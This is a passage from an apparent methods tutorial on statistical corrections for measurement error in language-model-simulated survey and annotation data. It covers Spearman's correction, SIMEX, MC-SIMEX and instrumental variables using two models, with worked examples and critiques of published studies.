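| Extraversion | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Neuroticism | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
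| Openness | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The correction adds at most 0.10, so noise in the questionnaires explains little of the difference between simulated and real people, and almost none of the failure of personas that contain only demographic facts.

Some of the high correlations reflect how much information the full personas contained about what the model had to predict. For example, they included a separate conscientiousness questionnaire. People's scores on it had a correlation of 0.72 with the trait being predicted, compared with 0.79 for the simulation.

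Omega is also an imperfect measure of a model's errors. If a model infers from a persona that someone is outgoing and answers every extraversion question accordingly, its answers will be highly consistent and omega will be high, even if the person is not outgoing.

### Correcting only the human side

A simulated correlation may look exaggerated only because noise has weakened the human one. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) tested this in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* by correcting only the human correlations. They used data from 272 Taiwanese students who had completed seven questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, mood and loneliness. Each model received a student's answers to one questionnaire and predicted that student's answers to the others. They always took the model's most probable answer, so the simulated answers contained no run-to-run noise. The 14 models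 were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, two families from 2024.

Hsu and colleagues then regressed the simulated correlations on the human ones. A slope above 1 means the simulated correlations are generally stronger. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the slope was still between 1.19 and 1.39 after the correction, so noise in the human answers did not seem to explain all of the amplification. They contrast this with a study by Yi-Fei Liu and colleagues, which found corrected slopes close to 1. In that study, models were given people's answers to a personality test and predicted their answers to nine other questionnaires.

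The result from Taiwan depends heavily on the reliability estimates. It comes from treating each questionnaire as one measure, although several cover distinct traits, such as positive and negative mood. When Hsu and colleagues split the questionnaires into 16 subscales, the corrected slopes fell to between 0.62 and 0.92, which would mean the models weakened the correlations. Some subscales had only two questions, and the lowest alpha was 0.30. Hsu and colleagues argue that such low values understate reliability and so inflate the corrected human correlations.

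They repeated the analysis without the less reliable subscales. With a minimum alpha of 0.70, the slopes were between 0.80 and 1.05, and with a minimum of 0.80 they were between 1.22 and 1.36. The stricter minimum leaves only five subscales and ten correlations, and it changes both which traits are compared and how reliably they are measured. The results are therefore weak evidence that amplification remains after the correction.

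Even a slope reliably above 1 would not prove that the models exaggerate psychological differences. The simulated students differed only in their answers to the questionnaire in the prompt, so little else could make their predicted answers vary. Even correct predictions from one questionnaire would produce correlations that are too strong, as the perfect persona averages did in the earlier example. Removing noise from the human answers does not add the individual variation that is missing from the simulated ones.

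Whether to correct the human ratings for unreliability depends on the question. If their reliability is 0.61, as it was for the answers in Twin-2K-500, an observed correlation of 0.16 with age group implies a correlation of about 0.20 with people's stable views. An analyst predicting the results of a human survey should compare the simulation with 0.16. For questions about stable views, the analyst should use 0.20 and also remove the random noise from the simulated ratings, because correcting only the human ratings would make case A, at 0.137, look worse than it is.

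### Dividing accuracy by people's own consistency

Some studies adjust accuracy scores in a similar way, dividing a simulation's accuracy by how accurately people reproduce their own answers. They report the ratio as normalised accuracy. Joon Sung Park and colleagues calculated the 85% figure for agents built from interviews this way. In Twin-2K-500, people's repeated answers are about 82% accurate, so GPT-4.1-mini's 72.7% becomes 89%.

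Dividing puts the score in context, since we shouldn't expect a simulation to match answers that people themselves don't repeat. The ratio also makes it easier to compare topics on which people are consistent with topics on which they aren't. But this calculation is not a version of Spearman's correction, which was derived for correlations, not for percentages of matching answers.

Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions and give their stable answer 90% of the time. Their answers on two occasions then match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A simulation that always gave the stable answer would match 90% of their responses, for a normalised accuracy of 110% (90/82). Coin tosses would match 50% and score 61%. A simulation that matched 73% would score 89%, but it would give the stable answer only about 79% of the time, assuming that people's slips are unrelated to its mistakes.

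A simulation can also have a normalised score near 90% and still predict very poorly how people differ. Zhang and Ma tested six models on 17 decision-making tasks from Twin-2K-500. The models' accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and the best matched the 71.7% that Olivier Toubia and colleagues, who created the dataset, had reported for their own simulation. But the correlations between real and simulated answers across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Normalised accuracy therefore has the same weakness as ordinary accuracy when used to test attribute links.

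### Overcorrection and impossible values

If the reliability estimate is too low, the corrected correlation is too high. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, cites simulations in which Cronbach's alpha was about 0.55 for a test whose true reliability was 0.70. Using that alpha would make a corrected correlation 13% too large if only one measure needed correction, and 27% too large if both did.

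The corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. In a 1978 study of 488 schoolchildren, two questionnaires about self-image had an observed correlation of 0.57 and reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.55, so Spearman's formula gives 1.03. Moss calculates a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 1, so the data are compatible with the questionnaires measuring either the same trait or two traits that overlap imperfectly.

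Very low reliabilities cause much larger errors. Li and Ni estimated the reliability of their two image-difficulty scores for each of 100 image classes, using only two training runs. Some estimates were close to zero or negative. Spearman's formula gave correlations beyond ±1 in 70 of the classes, and the largest was about 24,000. Li and Ni prove that even if separate runs are used to estimate the correlation and the reliabilities, the formula's average squared error is still infinite, because a reliability estimate will occasionally fall extremely close to zero.

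They propose correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper end of each reliability's confidence interval, which keeps the correction modest. In simulations with 500 cases and a reliability of 0.2, this cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 cases, the rule made no correction 87% of the time and was about as accurate as never correcting.

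Low reliability in simulated feedback is more likely to come from a lack of variation than from small samples, since simulated annotators are usually cheap enough to add. A model that gives nearly every persona the same answer can have very low reliability even if its answers hardly change between runs. On the questions where GPT-5.4 gave every simulated Singaporean the same answer, the reliability and the correlation are both undefined, and no formula can recover the link between attributes and preferences.

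### Wider intervals

The correction increases both the estimate and its uncertainty. With 200 simulated annotators in case A, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.00 to 0.27. Dividing both ends by 0.857 gives 0.00 to 0.32, so the evidence that the link exists is no stronger than before.

This calculation treats the reliability as known. If the analyst estimated it, the interval should be wider still. Moss gives an example with an observed correlation of 0.20 and reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, each estimated from 100 people. The corrected correlation is 0.40, but its interval runs from −0.16 to almost 1. Moss's method is deliberately cautious, so its intervals are somewhat too wide. The older method he compares it with ignores the uncertainty in the reliabilities, and in his simulations its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time on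 average.

### Slopes, standardised gaps and log-odds

A gap in points needs no correction for random noise, as case A showed.

However, researchers often report gaps in standard deviations, which noise does affect. The human gap is 8/25, or 0.32 standard deviations. In case A it is 8/29.2, or 0.27, because noise enlarges the standard deviation. Dividing this by the square root of the reliability restores 0.32. Expressing the simulated gap in human standard deviations avoids the problem but requires human data.

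The same distinction matters when the noisy rating is the predictor. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* shows that noise multiplies the slope by the reliability if the predictor keeps its original units, but by the square root of the reliability if the analyst has standardised it. In the earlier example, one standard deviation of human rating was associated with 2.5 extra days of chatbot use a month. For the noisy rating, the figure is 2.14 days. Dividing by the square root of the reliability, 0.857, gives the correct 2.5, while dividing by the reliability itself, 0.735, gives 2.9.

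For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts usually estimate effects as differences in log-odds, and dividing these by a reliability corrects them only approximately. In *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, Tribbia (2026) tested this correction on artificial data about 100,000 chatbot users, in which better answers made people more likely to use the product. The true coefficient was 1.0, but the uncorrected estimate was 0.876 because the measure of the quality each user experienced was noisy. Dividing by a reliability of 0.861 raised the estimate to 1.017 and moved the 95% interval from 0.79–0.96 to 0.92–1.11. Tribbia warns that the same step may overcorrect when the relationship is less linear.

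In that example, the noise was in the predictor. When the simulated choice is the outcome, no single divisor corrects the difference in log-odds. In the earlier example with 15% of choices wrong in each direction, the gap in percentage points shrank to 0.7 of its true size. If 60% of one group and 50% of the other truly prefer an answer, dividing the simulated difference in log-odds by 0.7 raises it from 0.28 to 0.40, close to the true 0.41. If the true shares are 95% and 85%, the same division raises it from 0.41 to only 0.59, less than half of the true 1.21.

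The solution is to correct each group's share first and convert it to log-odds afterwards. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are again the two error rates, the corrected share is

$$p = \frac{p^* - a_0}{1 - a_0 - a_1}$$

The simulated shares of 81.5% and 74.5% then become 95% and 85%, and the log-odds are correct too. But the error rates measure how often simulated choices differ from people's, so the analyst needs some human choices to estimate them.

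## Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX)

Spearman's formula works because random noise weakens a correlation by a known factor. Many other statistics, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression with several predictors, have no such simple formula. For these, Cook and Stefanski (1994), in *Simulation-Extrapolation Estimation in Parametric Measurement Error Models*, proposed adding more noise to the data, measuring how far the estimate moves, and extrapolating back to the estimate that noise-free data would give.

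### The algorithm

SIMEX corrects for classical error in a predictor. Suppose an analyst uses simulated ratings to predict how often people use a chatbot. The steps are as follows:

1. Estimate the variance of the error, $\sigma^2$. If two runs of the same prompt have independent errors, the difference between them has a variance of $2\sigma^2$, so half of that variance is the estimate.
2. Add artificial noise to the ratings at several levels $t$, such as 0, 1 and 2. At level $t$, the added noise has a variance of $t\sigma^2$.
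3. Rerun the regression at each level many times, with new random noise each time, and average the slopes.
4. Plot the average slopes against $t$ and fit a curve.
5. Extend the curve to $t = -1$ and read off the slope.

In symbols, the rating at level $t$ is

$$\hat{Y}_t = \hat{Y} + \sqrt{t}\,\sigma Z$$

where $Z$ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The original error and the added noise together have a variance of $(1+t)\sigma^2$, which is zero when $t$ is −1. Nobody can add a negative amount of noise, so the last step has to be an extrapolation.

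Suppose the true slope is 1, the true predictor has a variance of 1, and the error has a variance of 0.25. The average slope at level $t$ is then $1/(1 + 0.25(1+t))$:

| Noise level | Total error variance | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (no error) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 (original data) | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The analyst sees only the last three rows. A straight line fitted to them gives 0.91 at level −1, and a quadratic curve gives 0.97. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (Spicker, Wallace and Yi, 2021) lists a third common choice, $a + b/(c+t)$. The slope in this example is exactly $4/(5+t)$, so this third curve fits perfectly and gives the correct answer of 1.

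Here the analyst could have skipped the simulation and divided 0.80 by the reliability, which is also 0.80. But the same SIMEX steps work for any model the analyst can refit, and they also correct the coefficients of other predictors. In the earlier example of chatbot use, noise in the ratings created a false age effect of 0.22 days a month. SIMEX with a quadratic curve reduces it to 0.05.

### Bias, variance and the choice of curve

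The quadratic curve does well in the example because the error is small. If the error variance were 1, as large as the variance of the true predictor, the slopes at levels 0, 1 and 2 would be 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25. The quadratic would give a corrected slope of only 0.75, and the straight line 0.61. The review *Simulation Extrapolation Method for Measurement Error* describes SIMEX as a partial correction.

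According to *A Review of Measurement Error Bias-Correction in Nutritional Epidemiology* (Peng, 2020), when errors are small, the bias of an uncorrected estimate is proportional to the error variance, while the bias left after a straight-line extrapolation is proportional to the square of that variance. In the worked example, halving the error variance from 0.25 to 0.125 cuts the uncorrected bias from 0.20 to 0.11 and the remaining bias from 0.09 to 0.03. Peng reports that statisticians prefer quadratic extrapolation to straight-line extrapolation.

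A wrong estimate of the error variance can distort the result more than a poor choice of curve. Suppose that only 0.10 of the example's error variance of 0.25 comes from differences between runs of the model, and the rest comes from error that is the same in every run. An analyst who estimated the error variance from repeated runs would add too little noise at each level, and the quadratic would reach only 0.87.

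Repeated measurements can also differ in quality. Spicker and colleagues analysed blood pressure readings from the Framingham Heart Study, where the distribution of readings differed between clinic visits. Standard SIMEX can handle this if everyone has the same set of readings. If some people missed visits, the amount of error differs between people, and a single variance no longer describes it. The same problem would arise if an analyst averaged ratings from three language models for some personas but used only one model's ratings for others.

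The standard version also assumes normally distributed errors. Errors in a language model's ratings are unlikely to be normal, since the ratings have fixed limits and often cluster on a few values. *Nonparametric simulation extrapolation for measurement error models* (2021) extends the method to errors with other distributions.

SIMEX usually reduces bias but increases variance, because extending a curve beyond the data magnifies chance errors in its shape. Xie and Ogden (2026), in *Bias Correction for Scalar-on-Density Regression Models*, tested this with predictors that are whole distributions, such as the spread of a person's activity levels over a day. They could not simply add noise, so they re-estimated each distribution from between 10 and 1,000 measurements and extrapolated to infinitely many. In most of their artificial datasets, SIMEX reduced the total error, which combines bias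 and variance, and the most flexible of three curves tended to do best. With only 50 people and noisier outcomes, total error increased because the extra variance outweighed the reduction in bias.

Simulating more annotators would reduce this variance, but only if the outcome is also simulated. If the outcome is real chatbot use, the number of real users limits the precision.

### Why SIMEX cannot correct an attribute link

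For an attribute link, the simulated judgement is the outcome, so the analyst would have to add the noise to that judgement. As in case A, random noise at any level leaves the gap between age groups unchanged on average. The points therefore form a horizontal line, and extending it to level −1 returns the original gap.

The following table shows the results of applying SIMEX with a quadratic curve to the three earlier simulations. The amount of noise is taken from repeated runs, with the same run-to-run reliabilities as before (0.735 in case A and 0.9 in the others).

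| Ratings | Gap at levels 0, 1 and 2 | Gap after SIMEX | Correlation after SIMEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: random noise | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0.157 |
| Case B: pulled towards the average | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0.105 |
| Case C: stereotypes | 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 0.53 |
| Human | – | 8 | 0.16 |

The gap was already right in case A. It was wrong in cases B and C, and SIMEX doesn't correct it. SIMEX does change the correlations, because the added noise increases the spread of the ratings, but they are almost the same as those from Spearman's formula, which takes less work.

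SIMEX assumes that more error produces more bias. Adding random noise does not worsen compression or stereotyping, so the experiment provides no information about them. In a small dataset, the three points will also scatter around the horizontal line by chance. Extrapolation magnifies that scatter, so SIMEX might appear to find a correction where there is none.

Shaw and Shepherd (2026), in *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, note that errors in an outcome are a particular problem when they depend on the predictors. In their example, which uses the health records of 10,335 mothers and children, childhood asthma was recorded incorrectly about 10% of the time. They correct such errors using 996 records that a research nurse checked by hand. The equivalent for simulated annotators is a set of human judgements.

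### MC-SIMEX for choices between two answers

When the judgement is a choice instead of a rating, random mistakes shrink the gap between groups, and adding more of them shrinks it further, which produces a curve. Helmut Küchenhoff, Samuel Mwalili and Emmanuel Lesaffre introduced misclassification SIMEX (MC-SIMEX), a version of SIMEX for such errors, in 2006. *SIMEX- And MCSIMEX-Algorithm for Measurement Error Models* (Lederer and Seibold, 2019) provides free software for both versions.

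The analyst first puts the error rates in a table, the *misclassification matrix*:

$$\Pi = \begin{pmatrix} 1-a_0 & a_0 \\ a_1 & 1-a_1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row is for people who prefer answer B. The simulation correctly picks B for a share $1-a_0$ of them and wrongly picks A for a share $a_0$. The second row is for people who prefer A, and its first entry is the share for whom the simulation wrongly picks B. To add error, the analyst randomly switches simulated choices at these same rates. Doing this once is equivalent to multiplying the matrix by itself, so data at level $t$ contain the errors described by $\Pi^{1+t}$. At $t=-1$ the exponent is zero, and the resulting matrix has no errors.

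In the earlier example, 60% of older annotators and 50% of younger ones prefer A, and the simulation gets 15% of choices wrong in each direction. The gap is 7 points in the simulated data, 4.9 after one extra round of switching and 3.4 after two. Extending a quadratic curve through these three values back to zero error gives a gap of 9.7 points, close to the true 10.

MC-SIMEX does much worse on the log-odds scale when preferences are nearly unanimous:

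| True shares preferring A | Log-odds difference at levels 0, 1 and 2 | After MC-SIMEX | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 0.28, 0.20, 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 95% and 85% | 0.41, 0.23, 0.15 | 0.68 | 1.21 |

In the second row, the difference falls so steeply near zero error that a quadratic fitted to the three visible points misses most of the rise. Correcting each group's share with the formula from the previous section before taking the difference gives the right answer in both rows. That formula is the better choice for a simple comparison of two groups.

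Direct correction can break down when error rates are high. If the simulation gets 40% of choices wrong in each direction and picks A for 62% of a small group, the formula gives a corrected share of 110%. *Simulation-free extrapolation for misspecified models induced by categorizing an error-prone continuous covariate* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites this kind of instability as a weakness of direct correction and develops a version of MC-SIMEX that calculates the effect of extra errors from the matrix instead of simulating it.

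Zhao and Wang applied SIMEX to people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They had sorted these people into five groups by fat intake, based on what each person remembered eating on a single day. They estimated that this misplaced about 37% of those who belonged in the highest or lowest group and over 70% of those who belonged in the middle three. After correction, the differences in body mass index and obesity between the highest and lowest groups were larger.

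Zhao and Wang could estimate these error rates from repeated food reports because a person's daily intake varies around their usual intake. Repeated runs of a language model vary around the model's usual choice, which may differ from the person's. The analyst therefore still has to compare simulated choices with human ones to estimate $a_0$ and $a_1$.

Those comparisons also have to cover each group separately. In another earlier example, half of each age group prefers A, but the simulation's false-A rate is 25% for older annotators and 15% for younger ones, which creates a false gap of 5 points. If the analyst applies the average error rates to everyone, MC-SIMEX increases the false gap to 7.4 points. With the correct rates for each group, it reduces the gap to less than 1 point.

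Even with accurate error rates, the correction can increase the total error. In *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables*, Yang, McFowland and colleagues (2020) compared MC-SIMEX with their own instrumental-variable method. They trained a model on 200 breast tumour cases to predict whether a tumour was malignant, and used its predictions to explain an artificial outcome. Over 100 repetitions, MC-SIMEX moved the average estimate from 0.463 to 0.519, closer to the true value of 0.5, but raised the standard error from 0.014 to 0.059. The total error across all the coefficients in the regression nearly doubled, from 0.0028 to 0.0051.

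### When the errors are related to another predictor

SIMEX can also make a coefficient worse on average, however large the dataset. Yang and colleagues proved this for a regression with two predictors, one measured with error and the other exactly, when the error is correlated with the exact predictor. For simulated annotators, this could happen if an analyst predicted chatbot use from age and simulated ratings, and the simulated ratings were too high for older people.

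Let $\beta_1$ be the true coefficient of the rating, $\sigma_1^2$ the variance of the true rating, $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the error, $\sigma_2^2$ the variance of age, and $c$ the covariance between the error and age. If the true rating is unrelated to both age and the error, the bias in the coefficient of age at noise level $t$ is

$$-\beta_1\,\frac{c\,\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_2^2\,\big(\sigma_1^2 + (1+t)\,\sigma_e^2\big) - c^2}$$

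Adding noise makes the denominator larger and the bias smaller. Extrapolating in the opposite direction, towards level −1, therefore makes the bias larger.

For example, suppose the true coefficients of rating and age are both 1, both variables have a variance of 1, and the error has a variance of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.3 with age, so the covariance $c$ is 0.15. The coefficient of age is 0.88 in the original data, 0.90 at level 1 and 0.91 at level 2. A quadratic curve through these points gives 0.85 at level −1, which is further from the true value of 1 than the uncorrected estimate of 0.88.

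The reason is that the error has one part that rises by 0.15 for each unit of age and another that is random. The regression's weight on the rating also applies to the age-related error, so the coefficient of age falls to compensate. Random noise reduces the weight on the rating, and therefore the compensation. SIMEX removes the effect of the random noise, which restores both in full.

This is not rare. When the true rating is unrelated to age, it only requires that the error be correlated with age and have a variance no larger than that of the true rating. Yang and colleagues also demonstrated the problem with predicted house prices, whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 with another predictor. That predictor's true coefficient was 1.0, but the average estimate was 0.483 without correction and 0.401 with SIMEX.

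### SIMEX with GPT-5.4 as the judge

Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) used SIMEX in *What Makes a Good Response?*, where some of the predictors were a language model's judgements. They collected 343 interview transcripts from 14 research projects and asked which kinds of answer contribute most to a project's findings. GPT-5.4 rated 16,940 answers on seven characteristics, each from 1 to 3. It also compared each answer with the project's published results and rated its contribution from 1 to 5. This contribution rating was the regression's outcome. The other three predictors, such as answer length, did not need a judge.

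Experienced human annotators rated 100 excerpts, three annotators per excerpt, to check the model's ratings. Ivey and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. This is a different measure from the Cronbach's alpha described earlier. For SIMEX, they treated Krippendorff's alpha as the reliability of each judged predictor and added normally distributed noise to match. They estimated standard errors by repeating the analysis on 500 bootstrap samples, drawn at random with replacement from the original data.

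| Characteristic of the answer | GPT-5.4's agreement with humans (alpha) | Coefficient without SIMEX | Coefficient with SIMEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the research question | 0.69 | 0.922 | 1.320 |
| Shows what an experience means to the person | 0.87 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Specific | 0.79 | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| Relevant to the interviewer's question | 0.76 | 0.081 | 0.040 (not significant) |
| Goes beyond what was asked | 0.80 | 0.093 | 0.002 (not significant) |
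| Understandable out of context | 0.68 | 0.030 | −0.013 (not significant) |
| Clear | 0.61 | 0.002 (not significant) | 0.011 (not significant) |

Ivey and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with the original regression. Relevance to the research question is still by far the strongest predictor, and clarity still makes no detectable difference. The result for clarity is especially convincing because the true effect would be tiny even if noise had halved the coefficient. Without SIMEX, the 95% confidence interval for clarity's standardised coefficient ran from −0.011 to 0.012, compared with an estimate of 0.536 for relevance.

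The smaller effects are less certain, since three of them lost statistical significance under SIMEX. Those three may have been false, because noise in the relevance ratings could have caused part of relevance's effect to be attributed to other characteristics, just as noisy ratings created a false age effect in the chatbot example. But GPT-5.4's errors on different characteristics may be related, in which case SIMEX could have made those coefficients less accurate. The analysis can't distinguish between these explanations.

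The rise in the coefficient of relevance, from 0.92 to 1.32, may not be an improvement either. GPT-5.4 judged both the predictors and the outcome, so its errors in the two could be correlated. Ivey and colleagues found signs of this when they examined the 40 ratings that differed most from human ones. Ten concerned short replies such as "mm-hmm", which GPT-5.4 rated lower than people did on most measures. If it underrates both the relevance and the contribution of short replies, the two ratings will be linked more strongly than they should be. SIMEX assumes that the errors are independent of the outcome, so it would strengthen this inflated link further, as if it had been weakened.

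The unchanged conclusions therefore show that independent random noise in the predictors, of roughly the assumed size, would not overturn the main findings. They do not rule out errors that the predictors and the outcome share. Ivey and colleagues also repeated the original regression with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, and relevance was again by far the strongest predictor. But Gemini, too, judged both the predictors and the outcome. Taking the predictors from one model and the outcome from the other would be a better test, although the two models may still make some of the same mistakes.

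## Instrumental variables and repeated model judgements

SIMEX requires an estimate of how much error a predictor contains. The instrumental variables method instead uses a second measure, the *instrument*, of the same thing. The instrument can also contain errors, as long as they are unrelated to the errors in the first measure.

### How an instrument works

In an earlier example, each extra point of human rating went with 0.10 more days of chatbot use a month. Let $D$ be a person's days of use, $\beta$ the true slope, and $u$ everything else that affects use:

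$$D = \alpha + \beta Y + u$$

Two language models simulate each person's rating, and each adds its own error to the human rating $Y$:

$$\hat{Y}_1 = Y + \varepsilon_1, \qquad \hat{Y}_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2$$

Suppose the errors are unrelated to each other, to $Y$ and to $u$. The second model's rating then has a covariance of $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ with days of use and a covariance of $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ with the first model's rating. Dividing one by the other gives the true slope:

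$$\beta_{IV} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_2, D)}{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_2, \hat{Y}_1)} = \frac{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = \beta$$

With as much noise as in case A, an ordinary regression on either model's ratings gives a slope of 0.074. The two covariances are 62.5 and 625, so the instrumental variables estimate is their ratio, 0.10.

An instrument must be correlated with the predictor (*relevance*) and unrelated both to the predictor's error and to $u$ (*exclusion*). Analysts can check relevance in the data, but they need to know some of the true values to check exclusion.

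Either model's rating could serve as the predictor. In *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (2019), the economists Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv use each measure as the instrument for the other and combine the results, a method they call *obviously related instrumental variables* (ORIV). In the simplest case, the combined estimate is the average of the two ratios:

$$\beta_{ORIV} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_2, D)}{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_1, \hat{Y}_2)} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_1, D)}{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_1, \hat{Y}_2)}\right]$$

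This spares the analyst an arbitrary choice between the two measures and makes fuller use of the data.

The two models' errors can differ in size. The instrument can also compress the scale without biasing the estimate, because this shrinks both covariances in the ratio equally, but compression in the predictor does bias it. Suppose both models behave as in case B, shrinking differences between people to 0.375 of their real size and adding independent noise. An ordinary regression then gives 0.104, which is nearly right only because compression raises the slope and noise lowers it by a similar amount. The instrument removes only the effect of the noise, so the estimate rises to 0.267. Since simulated answers are often compressed, using an instrument can easily make the estimate less accurate.

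### When two models make the same mistakes

If the models' errors have a covariance of $c$, the covariance between their ratings is $\mathrm{Var}(Y) + c$, and the estimate becomes

$$\beta_{IV} = \beta \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y) + c}$$

The instrument treats any error that the models share as if it were part of the true rating. The table shows the share of the true slope that each method recovers when the true ratings have a variance of 1 and each model's errors have a variance of 0.5:

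| Correlation between the models' errors | Ordinary regression | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the instrument removes less than a third of the bias, and adding more people doesn't help. Using two runs of one model is usually worse, because both runs share every error the model makes consistently.

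The estimate can also be too high. If both models overrate how much programmers like chatbot answers, and programmers use chatbots more often for other reasons, the models' errors are related to $u$ and inflate the slope.

When models choose between two answers, the instrumental-variable estimate is biased even if their mistakes are independent. Suppose half of people prefer answer A, and each model gets 15% of choices wrong in each direction. An ordinary regression on one model's choices recovers 0.7 of the true slope, while the instrumental-variable estimate is 1.43 times the true slope (1/0.7). This happens because the formula for $\beta_{IV}$ assumes errors are unrelated to the truth, but mistakes in a two-way choice always depend on the true choice. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) describes additive-error methods as ill-suited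 to categorical labels for this reason.

### How many errors models share

Current models share many of their errors. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had sixteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, predict what percentage of a population would choose each answer to 961 survey questions. For each pairing of a GPT model with a Claude model of similar accuracy, the correlation between their errors was between 0.68 and 0.81.

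Bang and colleagues measure accuracy by the number of randomly chosen respondents whose answers would together give an equally accurate estimate. The best model was as accurate as 23 respondents. All sixteen models together were only as accurate as 25, but would have matched 207 if their errors had been unrelated. When the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Bang and colleagues suggest that models without web search draw on largely the same public record and so miss the same information.

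Some shared errors do not bias a slope. If every model overestimates support for a policy by 10 points in every country, comparisons between countries are still correct. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) separated these constant errors from the rest, using six models, 60 questions and 12 countries. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, but about two-thirds of that shared part was constant across countries. Shared errors that varied by country made up 21% of the total variance, and errors specific to one model made up 42%. So when the constant shared errors are excluded, about a third of the remaining variance is still common to the models. With an error correlation of one third, the instrument in the table would recover 86% of the slope.

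Models that judge text also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers classify how pairs of sentences relate and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli calculates that the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. On RewardBench, a test that requires choosing between two chatbot answers, it was equivalent to 2.0, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.44.

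Choosing models from different families reduces shared error a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. The error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. Choosing more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tended to share more errors.

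The way a study defines error can make models' errors look more correlated than they are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Spiro calculated each error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Under this definition, two forecasters who correctly give an event a 50% chance are counted as making identical errors whatever happens.

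Comparing simulated ratings with individual people's ratings has the same drawback. Two models that both return the correct average for a persona make the same error for each person, equal to that person's deviation from the average. Their errors are therefore highly correlated, but the instrument is still valid because the deviation is unrelated to either model's rating.

Shared stereotypes do invalidate it. In the European survey experiment described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini both relied too heavily on whichever personal value was closest to the question. But models do not always make the same errors about the same groups. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini erred in opposite directions on a question about vaccines. Six sociodemographic facts explained 28% of the variation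 in Claude's errors and 7% in GPT's.

The most important correlation here is between two models' errors across individual annotators who rate chatbot answers. None of these studies measured it, and doing so requires those annotators' own ratings.

### Two Claude models and a wage regression

In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, Espinal Maya (2026) used one Claude model as an instrument for another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored how much generative AI could help with 18,796 work tasks from O*NET, an American database of occupations. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3,666 of the same tasks. Espinal Maya then used the average score for each occupation to predict wages.

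The coefficient was 0.080 with Haiku's scores and 0.078 with Sonnet's. Using Sonnet's scores as an instrument for Haiku's raised it to 0.100. The paper calls this ORIV, although its reported estimate uses the instrument in only one direction. Espinal Maya concludes that the 25% increase is direct evidence of classical error in the scores.

But the increase doesn't show this. Leaving aside the other variables in the regression, the ratio of the two estimates is

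$$\frac{\beta_{IV}}{\beta_{OLS}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_2, D)}{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_1, D)} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y}_1)}{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_1, \hat{Y}_2)}$$

where $\beta_{OLS}$ is the estimate from ordinary regression and $D$ is now the wage. If two scores have the same spread and are equally related to wages, the first fraction is 1. The second is above 1 whenever the scores are positively but imperfectly correlated. The estimate would therefore rise even if both models had really scored the prestige of each job.

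The same two estimates are compatible with very different true slopes. If the models' errors are independent, the true slope is 0.100. If the errors have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.133. If the errors are related to wages, it could be below 0.080 or even zero. Espinal Maya argues that the errors are unrelated to wages because the prompt never mentioned pay. But a language model's training data contain plenty of information about which jobs pay well, and this could still affect its scores.

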